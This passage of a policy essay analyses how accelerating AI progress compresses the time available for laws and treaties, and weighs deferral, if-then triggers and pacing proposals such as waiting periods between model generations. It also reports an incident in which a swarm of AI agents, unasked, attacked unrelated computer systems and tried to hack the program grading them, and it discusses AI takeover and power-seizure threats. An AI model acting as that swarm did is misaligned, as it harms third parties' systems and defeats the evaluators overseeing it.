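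This result is compatible with the Saudi one, since being rushed may do more harm than working quickly. The Canadian doctors chose their own pace after hearing the instruction, while the Saudi doctors were repeatedly told that they were late.

Time pressure also has little effect on some choices. An earlier experiment had suggested that people are more generous when they decide fast. *Registered Replication Report* (Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues, 2017) combined the results of 21 laboratories that repeated the experiment, in which people decided how much money to give to a shared project. Those who had to answer within ten seconds gave 0.37 percentage points less than those who had to wait, which is practically no difference. In the original data, the faster group gave 8.6 points more.

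Some psychologists have argued that careful thought makes complicated choices worse. In *On Making the Right Choice* (2006), Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues reported that people chose better between cars with many features after solving puzzles for a few minutes than after thinking about the cars. Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2015) repeated the test with 399 people and found no advantage. There is little reason to think that deliberation generally does harm, though it can be useless.

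American officials planned President Kennedy's 1961 invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs for about a year, but Cuban forces defeated it in three days. Kennedy had far less time during the missile crisis but used it better. His advisers split into groups, wrote competing proposals and criticised one another's, and he stayed away from some meetings so that they would speak freely. Better procedures can partly make up for a lack of time, and governments can adopt them before a crisis begins.

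The experiments provide little evidence about the much longer periods that governments would usually have. Even at a factor of 100, ten years of warning would leave about five weeks, almost three times as long as the missile crisis. A capable committee can think hard about a single question in that time. It would do worse if it had to settle several others at the same time, as the queue implies, or if the answer depended on a two-year trial.

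## Which decisions to make early and which to leave

A government with more hard questions than it can settle could leave most of them until better AI can help. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this will work for many decisions, but the fifth premise of the argument is that it will fail for some. The difficulty is telling which decisions can wait.

### The case for leaving problems to later AI

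Suppose developers build AI that is safe and far more capable than people. Ten researchers who spend five years on a problem put in fifty researcher-years. A million AI systems, each as good as one of those researchers, could do the same amount of work in 26 minutes if they could divide it among themselves. Something similar has already happened in mathematics. Anyone who began a five-year project at the start of 2026 on one of the hundred most discussed open problems had about a one-in-three chance of seeing it solved within the year.

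*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of drug discovery. If AI will soon find drugs much faster than people can, searching by hand today mainly helps patients who need a drug before that AI arrives.

The argument also extends to almost everything except safety. If the first vastly superhuman AI is hostile to human interests, it will take over, and treaties prepared in advance will be useless. If it is on our side, it can help write better ones. Either way, people should work on making AI safe and leave the rest. Early work may also address the wrong problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that even someone trying hard in 1925 could not have foreseen many of the major challenges of the next century.

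This argument is persuasive when the solution is a piece of knowledge, such as a proof or the structure of a molecule. It is less persuasive for political decisions, which have deadlines and need other people's agreement. It also depends on safe AI arriving before those deadlines, and on people in power consulting it and taking its advice.

### Where deferral fails

Some problems arise before AI is capable enough to help solve them. MacAskill and Moorhouse's main example is a small group that uses moderately advanced AI to seize a country or an AI company. More capable AI might later be able to work out exactly how to restore the balance of power, but the group would control that AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come before an AI takeover, because AI could take control more easily with help from people who were already powerful.

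The chance to influence some later problems comes early. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027. The last significant one had lasted nearly sixty years with hardly any changes. If a new agreement lasted as long, and technology advanced ten times as fast, rules that diplomats wrote with today's satellites in mind would still apply after nearly six hundred years' worth of progress at today's pace.

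Long lead times cause trouble even when the deadline is far off. Political leaders and chief executives usually stay in office for years, and replacing one can take months or longer. Voters who want a careful president during very fast change have to elect that person before the change starts. If progress were ten times faster, a four-year term would contain forty years' worth of it, and if it were a hundred times faster, four hundred.

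Finally, some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that the United States and China promise to share the benefits of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), whichever country builds it first. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of winning, the two agree to split everything 80 to 20, and the value of a share is its square root, so each extra gain adds less value than the last. For the United States, a guaranteed 80% is then worth 0.89, while an 80% chance of everything is worth 0.80. For China, a guaranteed 20% is worth 0.45, while a 20% chance of everything is worth 0.20, so both countries should sign. Once the United States has won, keeping everything is worth 1 and sharing is worth 0.89, so it no longer has a reason to agree.

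The gain from signing shrinks even before anyone wins, as the outcome becomes more certain. If the American chance rose to 95% and the split changed to match, the gain to the United States would fall from 0.09 to 0.02. A serious weakness is that once one side has won, it has no more reason to keep its promise than it would have to sign a new agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such commitments credible would be very hard, though they hope AI could help.

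They also recommend early work that would make later AI more useful. Civil servants could get permission to use advanced models, and researchers could collect the data needed to train models for particular problems. Developers could decide how a model should behave when its instructions conflict. If a model is told to obey both the US Constitution and the president, for example, how sure must it be that a presidential order is unconstitutional before it refuses? Developers can't safely leave that question to the model, because its answer would depend on how they had trained it.

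Sometimes the best early decision is an agreement to wait. Countries could promise not to send probes to settle space beyond the Solar System without broad approval. That would leave time to work out how to govern settlement, with AI's help. They would have to make the promise before anyone launched a probe, because a probe would be hard to recall.

MacAskill and Moorhouse would mostly leave two subjects for later: nanotechnology, and technology for shaping what people want. They expect both to arrive late in the acceleration, when much better AI should be available, and recommend only that a few people become experts in them now. But late in the acceleration could still mean soon. An invention sixty years away at the old pace would take six years at tenfold acceleration and about seven months at hundredfold. Waiting is safe only if AI can give useful advice early enough for people to act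 on it before these technologies arrive.

### When to start

For decisions that people cannot defer, the comparison between lead time and warning time gives a simple rule. If the lead time is longer, work has to start before the first clear sign of a problem, by at least the difference:

head start needed = lead time − (warning time at the old rate ÷ acceleration factor)

Suppose again that a problem would give ten years' warning at today's rate of progress, but that the law takes three years instead of two. The last column of the table assumes that AI helps the legislature and the affected companies halve that time.

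| Acceleration factor | Warning time | Three-year law | With AI halving the lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 7 years to spare | 8.5 years to spare |
| 10 | 1 year | 2 years late | 6 months late |
| 100 | 5 weeks | 2 years 11 months late | 1 year 5 months late |

If technological change speeds up tenfold, AI assistance helps a lot, but the law is still six months late. To be on time, the legislature would have to work three times as fast as it does now, which some institutions have managed. If change speeds up a hundredfold, the legislature would have to work thirty times as fast.

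A legislature can get a head start by doing only part of the work on a law in advance. Suppose the three years consist of one year for research and drafting, one for negotiation and one for companies to prepare. If officials do the research and drafting beforehand, two years of work remain, which is still too long at a tenfold speedup. If the legislature also passes the law beforehand and suspends it until a stated sign appears, only the year of preparation remains, and the law is just in time. At a hundredfold speedup, companies would also have to finish preparing before the sign appears, because five weeks leaves time for little more than bringing the law into force.

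Warning time depends on when people recognise a sign, which may be well after it first appears. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that Anthropic's models as of 15 July had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published this on 5 November, 113 days later, even though it had seen extensive private data. A delay of that length would use up almost a third of the year's warning in the tenfold example, and would last about three times as long as the entire warning in the hundredfold example.

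Some dangers give no clear warning at any pace of change. For these, the rule requires preparation even if AI never accelerates anything. The acceleration factor only affects how many such dangers arrive each year.

### The cost of deciding too early

The lead-time rule alone implies that starting early never does harm. The main reason to doubt this is the Collingridge dilemma, since people know the least when they make the earliest decisions.

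In *The social control of technology* (1980), David Collingridge thought people should expect to be ignorant and choose decisions they could later correct, rather than rely on better forecasting. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list several of his suggestions, such as keeping more than one technical option open and choosing technologies that still work tolerably well when someone makes a mistake. A system of many small units also leaves more choices than one that depends on a few huge ones. By that standard, merging all advanced AI development into a single project would be a risky early decision, however good the reasons for it.

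*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, argues that the dilemma is less severe in practice than in theory. Regulators have often succeeded when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way. Millions of dirty cars were on the road before anyone cleaned them up, but scientists could understand exhaust fumes without being able to predict the car's future. Aviation and nuclear power are harder to analyse, yet engineers made them fairly safe by adding several layers of protection. It helped that these systems had a limited number of competent operators.

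The article adds that late control counts as success only if the damage isn't sudden or irreversible. It lists diffuse and weakly defined technologies among the hardest to manage, and AI fits that description well. But the most advanced models come from a handful of companies with very large data centres, which makes them easier to supervise than the many products built on them. Precautions at those companies may therefore be a better early step than detailed rules for every use of AI.

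We can also calculate the value of waiting. Suppose a legislature must choose between two designs for a law, each equally likely to be right, and researchers will find out which is right within two years. In made-up units, having the right law in force when the problem arrives is worth 100, having the wrong one is worth −40, and having none is worth 0. The legislature can pass a permanent law now, pass one now that it can replace later, losing 10 units if it does, or wait for the research. The table shows the average result of each option, given the chance that there will still be time to act once the research is finished.

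| Choice | 10% chance of still having time | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent law now | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Replaceable law now | 36.5 | 62.5 | 88.5 |
| Wait for the research | 10 | 50 | 90 |

Waiting is better than passing the permanent law if the chance of still having time to act later is more than 30%, but it is better than passing the replaceable law only if that chance is more than about 86%. Acceleration lowers the chance, so it strengthens the case for acting early, but mostly for acting in ways that people can undo.

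Training officials, drafting laws and studying what rights digital beings might need are easy to undo. If the acceleration never comes, governments can stop the work and will have lost little beyond the money spent. Giving AI systems legal rights is much harder to undo, and MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that some rights could help these systems gain power. They favour starting with research on which rights would be desirable.

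This preference for reversible decisions conflicts with one of the reasons for acting early. A promise between the United States and China to share power is useful only if the winner cannot withdraw it. Limits on a president's power are likewise useful only if the president cannot later remove them. People may therefore have to make a few permanent decisions while they still know little. Before they do, they should be fairly sure that the chance to agree is disappearing.

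### Commitments that wait for a sign

In an "if-then" commitment, the parties agree now on what they will do if a particular sign appears, and take no burdensome action until it does. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that limits on claiming resources in space could apply only once an explosion in AI capabilities has begun, or once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's economy. Governments that consider such a future absurd give up almost nothing by signing.

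MacAskill and Moorhouse also propose an agreed trigger for the start of that explosion, such as the point when AI has automated half the work of machine-learning researchers. They worry that if every advance is modest, people may never agree that something serious is happening. The trigger would only be an alarm, so governments would still have to decide in advance how to respond.

Even the alarm is hard to define. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, AI agents used interactively were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Measured in hours, AI was doing about 86% of the work, although this figure covers the whole company and an hour of an agent's time may be worth much less than an hour of a person's. But by Anthropic's count, also for August, AI completed only 26% of research and development work with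 no more than high-level supervision. Half the work had long been automated by the first measure, but only about a quarter had been by the second.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes Anthropic's own trigger. It applies only if the company observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI doing the research, not from extra computing power or other inputs.

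A trigger set at a doubling of the overall pace of progress is likely to go off much later than one based on labour. Cotra reasons that better algorithms are only one source of progress, so we would have to find them perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding them takes experiments as well as labour. If both matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, and by more as good ideas get harder to find. She very roughly estimates that researchers' work would have to speed up tenfold. On the same assumptions, automating half the labour, so that the total doubles, would speed up overall progress by only 20% to 30%, which someone watching the overall pace could easily miss.

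The trigger had its first real test in November 2026, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that AI progress at the company had roughly doubled in speed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, note that METR would not have been surprised by any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold of 2 lies well inside that range, so even METR, with its unusual access, could not be certain whether the company had crossed it. Outsiders had far less evidence, because Anthropic had redacted most of what METR found most informative.

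Anthropic then decided that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company announced this on 10 November in an amendment to its share prospectus, and based the decision on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though that assessment was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's future research.

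A trigger based on expectations gives more warning than one based on observed results, but it is easier to dispute. If the trigger is in a company's own rules, its managers can settle the dispute. Rival governments that had signed a treaty would need inspectors both sides trusted, and those inspectors would need to see the kind of evidence that Anthropic withheld from the public.

The doubling may also come too late to be a useful trigger. Cotra says that if the acceleration keeps feeding on itself, simple extrapolation, which she calls naive, leads to superintelligence within a year. If that is right, a legislature that waits for the doubling to start on a law that takes three years to pass will finish at least two years after superintelligence arrives.

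### How likely, and how soon

Few institutions will prepare for the acceleration without some idea of how likely it is and when it might come, and forecasters disagree widely about this. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records of predicting events. LEAP's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the panel's forecasts from April and May for a demanding milestone. To meet it, AI would have to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panel also forecast when most of its members would agree that this had happened.

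In August, Anthropic surveyed 1,334 of its own staff and 10,980 American adults, asking the two groups different questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The table adds a November forecast by the AI Futures Project, which publishes detailed scenarios of AI development.

| Forecasters | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on the LEAP panel | AI outperforms strong professionals in all non-physical jobs | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
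| Superforecasters on the panel | The same | Median 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Anthropic staff | AI able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% expect it |
| US adults | The same | 39% expect it |
| AI Futures Project | AI able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 | 35% to 65% chance |

Part of the gap comes from differences in the questions. Making one Nobel-level discovery is much easier than outperforming strong professionals in every office job. But more than half of Anthropic's staff also expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by 2030, compared with 5% of American workers. The staff see new models before the public does, but they also chose to work at an AI company, and many have a financial interest in its success, so their confidence is only moderate evidence.

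The panel may be too cautious. In the same survey, the median expert predicted that AI would reach a time horizon of at most 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, counting tasks that a model completes 80% of the time instead of half. Before the survey closed, METR reported that a model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project also underestimated the pace of progress. In August 2026, their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 in November, which is what Lifland and colleagues now infer from METR's report. All of them now expect AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Their forecast changed so much in three months that it could change again, in either direction.

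Planners should not aim for the median date in any case. The median expert gives an 80% chance that the milestone arrives before 2100 and, if it does, a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039, which together imply roughly a 20% chance by 2039. A government that needed five years to prepare and started in 2045, aiming for the experts' median of 2050, would be accepting at least that much risk of being too late. The milestone may also be the wrong event to prepare for. AI could speed up science before it can do every office job, and slow experiments could hold up technology long after it can.

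How much these dates matter depends on the cost of preparing, as two invented policies illustrate. The first costs $30 million, which pays for drafting emergency laws and training officials, and would prevent an average of $2 billion in harm if a dangerous acceleration came within ten years. The second requires every AI developer to get a licence, starting now. It costs the economy $5 billion a year, or $50 billion over the decade, and would prevent $200 billion in harm. The table shows the expected benefit minus the cost.

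| Policy | 5% chance of acceleration | 20% chance | 35% chance | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting and training | +$70 million | +$370 million | +$670 million | 1.5% |
| Licences for all developers | −$40 billion | −$10 billion | +$20 billion | 25% |

At a 5% chance, the government should pay for the drafting and training but not require licences. People who share the panel's expectations and people who share those of Anthropic's staff could support that funding without agreeing on dates, but they would probably disagree about requiring licences.

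The date matters separately from the probability. If the government could safely wait five years before requiring licences, they would cost $25 billion instead of $50 billion, and the policy would be worthwhile at a probability above 12.5%. Waiting would also give researchers time to improve the rules. But waiting five years would be a mistake if the acceleration started in the third year and the licensing system took two years to set up.

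MacAskill and Moorhouse compare preparation to home insurance, which nobody can buy once the house is on fire. The comparison suits the drafting and training, which cost little if nothing happens, but it suits the licences much less well, because their cost is a quarter of the harm they would prevent. Insurers also know from experience how often houses burn down, whereas nobody has comparable records for a century of technological change in a decade, let alone in a year, so the probabilities in these calculations will remain matters of judgement.

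## Slowing the pace instead of hurrying the decisions

If a law takes three years and a problem comes with one year's warning, people can start on the law sooner or delay the problem, which is the aim of pacing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gave the idea only a few paragraphs in March 2025. By the autumn of 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies were publicly calling for pacing.

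### Half the pace, twice the warning

Suppose, as before, that a government would have ten years' warning of a problem at the old rate of progress, and that AI could halve the three years a law takes. The table shows what the government gains if technological progress slows by half.

| Acceleration factor | Warning time | Three-year law | With AI halving the lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 year | 2 years late | 6 months late |
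| 5 | 2 years | 1 year late | 6 months to spare |
| 100 | 5 weeks | 2 years 11 months late | 1 year 5 months late |
| 50 | 10 weeks | 2 years 10 months late | 1 year 4 months late |

Halving the pace always doubles the warning time. At a tenfold speedup, the government gains another year, which, with AI's help, is enough to pass the law in time, but at a hundredfold speedup it gains only another five weeks.

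The compressed calendar shows why extra time is valuable, but not how much people need. In this example, the law is on time if progress speeds up by a factor of up to about 6.7 with AI's help, or 3.3 without it. Both limits depend on the lead time, which a calendar of inventions doesn't include. The calendar also leaves out the harm delay can do. A medical treatment thirty years away at the old pace would arrive in three years at ten times that pace and in six years at five times, so slowing from ten to five would make patients wait three years longer.

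Pacing proposals would slow the growth of AI capabilities, not technology itself. Scientists could keep using the models they already had, so halving the growth of AI capabilities would probably reduce the acceleration factor by less than half, at least at first.

### Three ways to lower the peak

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest three routes. One is for a leading country, or a group of allies, to build a lead large enough that it could slow down during the most dangerous period. But it would first have to go fast. Its rivals would also have to believe that it would not use its lead against them, which is why MacAskill and Moorhouse connect this route to promises to share power.

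Governments could also adopt rules that are sensible for other reasons and happen to slow development, such as compulsory pre-release tests for dangerous capabilities or welfare rights for AI systems with a reasonable claim to moral status. Such rules would probably need international agreement, because otherwise countries that ignored them would gain an advantage.

The remaining suggestion is to start the acceleration earlier, which, counterintuitively, can lower its peak pace. Suppose technology will advance by a century's worth of progress over the next ten years, whatever anyone does. If the first five years are ordinary, the other 95 years of progress have to fit into the last five, at 19 times the ordinary pace. If the acceleration starts at once, a steady 10 times is enough. A problem that would have come with ten years' warning at the old pace then comes with one year's warning instead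 of about six months.

Developers would improve their algorithms now, leaving fewer improvements to find once AI took over the research. Computing power would therefore limit the software feedback loop sooner. People would also have good AI advice for longer before the hardest problems arrived.

Starting early in this example gives up the five ordinary years, when a government would have had time to pass a law that takes three years. It is better only if people would have wasted those years, which is possible, since few institutions prepare for an acceleration they can't yet see. The loss of preparation time is certain, but the lower peak is a guess, because faster progress might, for instance, attract more investment in chips and so raise the limit that was supposed to stop the loop.

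The suggestion may also have come too late. METR estimates that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed by October 2026, which implies that the acceleration has already begun there.

### Why Amodei changed his mind

In a January 2026 essay, Amodei dismissed the idea of substantially slowing AI because he thought authoritarian countries would carry on regardless. But on 12 September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argues that AI companies must improve their models more slowly.

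One point was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI, a process called *recursive self-improvement* (RSI).

The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Without being asked, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. They sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. But Amodei worried that within six to twelve months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

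METR's later estimate supports the first reason, but only roughly. The figure of six to twelve months is Amodei's own judgement, and nobody has a record of similar incidents to check it against.

He also explained why he had thought little of the 2023 calls for a pause. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them to make later AI safe would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what can go wrong. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

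This is a good argument about technical safety research, which needs models to study. It is weaker for laws and treaties, which governments could have begun drafting in 2023 even though the details would have been uncertain.

### Three steps and five principles

The September essay proposed three steps, which people need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Some bank supervisors already work inside banks in this way.
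2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the plan into an outline for American legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post, summarises its five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

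1. **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** The government or licensed outsiders test models and can block both their release and further training.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** The first of the September steps becomes compulsory.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** Companies wait for a set period before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
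5. **Pacing the frontier.** Above certain levels of capability, companies may not train or deploy a model unless its safety and security have improved to match.

The waiting period would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. The law would set a minimum, so states could go further in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, approvingly quotes a further condition that a company that complied would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

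None of the five principles is federal law. Anthropic has adopted embedded evaluators voluntarily, and the White House accord encourages other companies to take similar steps. The administration has also moved towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, though this would not limit how fast either country develops AI.

Anthropic has also taken measures on its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, though safety and security researchers may use it. It postponed the start of training for its next generation of models from November to January at the earliest. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better tools for detecting misuse.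 Parekh notes that Amodei calls these measures experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic can end them at any time.

### What a waiting period can do

A waiting period adds a serial step to AI research. However many AI researchers a company can run, its newest model cannot start improving the next one until the wait ends. The table shows the largest effect a wait could have, assuming nobody makes progress during it. The generation lengths (the time from one frontier model to the next) are invented.

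| Waiting period | Pace if a generation takes 120 days | Pace if a generation takes 30 days | Most generations possible in a year | Delay over six generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | no fixed limit | none |
| 14 days | 90% | 68% | 26 | 84 days |
| 60 days | 67% | 33% | 6 | about 12 months |
| 90 days | 57% | 25% | 4 | about 18 months |

The 84 days come from a critic of the plan, Olle Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He assumes that people might lose control of AI after six more generations. Anthropic's 14 days per generation would then postpone the disaster by less than three months. He thinks Anthropic should stop, whatever its competitors do.

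On the same assumption, the proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days would gain 12 to 18 months. That roughly matches the extra year or two that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk. The voluntary version would gain far less. The real gains would be smaller in both cases, because people and older models would continue the research during the wait.

A 14-day wait would matter more if AI research became very fast. It barely slows research that produces a new generation of models every four months, but it could reduce the pace by almost a third if a generation came every month. With the wait, a sequence in which each model improves the next could never have more than 26 steps in a year. The rule therefore does little to slow the acceleration of 2026, but it could prevent the most extreme runaway progress.

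The six-week delay in training gives people less extra time than the compressed calendar might suggest. At a tenfold pace, six weeks contain more than a year of progress, but a legislature still gets only six more weeks to think, about 4% of the time it needs for a law that takes three years.

### Nine hours of agreement

The industry responded immediately to the September essay, at least in words. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the support of two of Amodei's main competitors. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, himself called for pacing and described AI development as "walking a narrow middle path", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google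 DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also agreed, Parekh writes, but Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia did not.

President Trump rejected the idea. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he told journalists in Ireland that whoever wins with AI wins, and called the people asking for a slowdown a negative force. On the flight home he insisted that he was not playing down the risks. About two weeks later he signed the accord with AI companies, which supports outside checks but sets no limit on speed.

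Agreeing to slow down proved easier than doing it, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) had warned within days. On 29 November, a day before Amodei's second essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. Nobody had agreed on what slowing down would mean, so this does not prove that the company broke its word, but it does show why Amodei wants a law. A company that waits 90 days while its competitors do not may lose most of its lead, because the leading American companies are, as he points out, rarely more than a few months apart.

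### Rivals who keep going

The same problem exists between countries. If American companies slowed down and Chinese ones did not, China might build the most powerful AI first, possibly with fewer precautions. Amodei calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to develop such AI first.

He answers that the United States has some time to spare. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. Even at its maximum effect, the 14-day wait would use up less than three of those months over six generations. A wait of 60 to 90 days could use up 12 to 18 months, the whole lead or more. The longer wait therefore depends on something else, such as China also slowing down or chip export controls extending the lead.

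Amodei wants both. The two may conflict, because a government will find it harder to win a rival's trust while trying to deprive it of chips. But rivals who partly copy American discoveries would also slow down somewhat if those discoveries came later, though nobody has measured how much.

### What delay would cost

Amodei can describe the harm of delay from personal experience, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, each year of delay will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented.

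A rough calculation gives an upper limit on the deaths that delay would cause. About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of some eight billion. If sufficiently advanced AI would prevent all those deaths from the day it arrived, which is an absurdly generous assumption, a one-year delay would mean 60 million more deaths. That equals the expected number of deaths from a 0.75% chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone. By this measure, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of such a catastrophe by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent only five million deaths a year, about half the number caused by cancer, a reduction of just over 0.06 points would be enough.

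Someone who believes that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that a year of safety research would remove a tenth of that risk, should accept the delay even under the absurd assumption. Someone who puts the whole risk at 0.01% should reject the delay in both cases. The calculation leaves out poverty, which delay would prolong, and future generations, who would never exist after a catastrophe. It also assumes that the benefit of waiting is as well established as the benefit of a cure.

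Delay might do less harm than these figures suggest, because patients are also waiting for things other than better AI. A drug already in a clinical trial will not arrive any later because Anthropic starts training a model in January instead of November. Where trials, factories or regulators limit how quickly cures arrive, AI companies could slow down for a while without delaying them by the same amount. But this argument also weakens the case for slowing down, because if slow experiments delay dangerous inventions too, people already have more warning than a tenfold calendar implies.

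*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives another reason not to delay everything. As people become richer, they tend to spend more on safety and take fewer risks, so society might handle the most dangerous stage more carefully after gaining some of AI's benefits. That favours slowing down late, when AI is useful but still under human control, provided people can recognise that moment.

### Rules that suit the companies

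Dave Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, objects that companies may gain from the rules they propose. A joint slowdown could let the leading companies spend less on the race while keeping their positions. Amodei nearly says this himself when he writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work ["without sacrificing commercial advantage"](his September essay).

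The five principles are less convenient for Anthropic than this suspicion implies. They exempt companies far from the frontier, so they would not burden small competitors. The speed limit would mainly restrict the company with the most capable model, often Anthropic in late 2026, and might let others catch up. Companies would also remain liable for harm. But who benefits will depend on the details. A company that helps define a "significantly more capable" model could suit the definition to its own plans, which is a good reason for someone else to write it.

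Commercial pressure may also explain why Anthropic does so much less than it recommends. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the gap between the company's 14 days and its recommended 60 to 90 days to investors who want new models. Anthropic's shares nevertheless rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. Investors evidently did not mind a six-week delay, though one morning's trading cannot show how they would react to a long one.

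Mowshowitz has a more basic objection to Anthropic's strategy of trying to raise standards by competing at the frontier, so that others copy its good practices. He thinks this also encourages others to race towards superintelligence, and that the standards at the end of the race are still far too low.

### Time that nobody uses

Slowing down is pointless if people waste the time. Anthropic has some early results. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. It also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. It is hard to judge how much this matters without knowing how serious the issues were, but finding so many suggests that the company had a use for the extra time.

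Governments have no comparable plan. A slowdown would help with the decisions at the centre of the compressed calendar argument only if legislatures, regulators and diplomats used the extra months. The EU's last-minute postponement of part of its AI Act is a warning that they might not. A slowdown with a list of tasks and dates would be more useful than one defined only by its length.

### Who should set the pace

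Companies have an interest in the answer, and so do governments that want to win a race. Opinion polls give a general picture of what the public thinks, but the results depend heavily on the question. When a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked American voters directly about speed, 72% wanted AI development to slow down and 8% wanted it to speed up. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of Americans said the government should keep rules for safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible.

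The Gallup question was about rules, with slower progress as a side effect, so someone who liked the current speed could still have said yes. Neither question was about how much slower AI should be, and neither mentioned a treatment that people would have to wait for. Both polls came before the acceleration of 2026.

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, proposes that a citizens' assembly set the pace. Randomly chosen members of the public would hear from experts, discuss the question at length and recommend an answer. This suits a question that is partly about values, such as how much risk people should accept to get cures sooner. The members don't have to win elections, and few would have money in AI companies.

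An assembly may also be slow. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly spent five weekends on abortion between November 2016 and April 2017. The referendum followed in May 2018, and the new law took effect in January 2019. At a tenfold pace, about four years of progress would occur during the five months of deliberation, and about 21 during the whole process. Halving that pace would still leave about two years of progress during the deliberation and ten during the whole process.

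An assembly therefore could not judge each new model. If a company released one every four months, the next would be out before the members had finished discussing the last. But they could decide on a rule in advance, such as how long the waiting period should be and what evidence of safety should shorten or lengthen it. An agency could then apply the rule within days. A permanent assembly with changing members would also save the months it takes to set up a new one.

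This would make an assembly fast enough for a tenfold decade, provided it met early and the government had already agreed to act on its decision. The assembly would still depend on experts, many of whom work for AI companies, and it could not bind other countries. Its members would also know little about the models that would exist two years later, so the rule would need a fixed date for a new assembly to review it.
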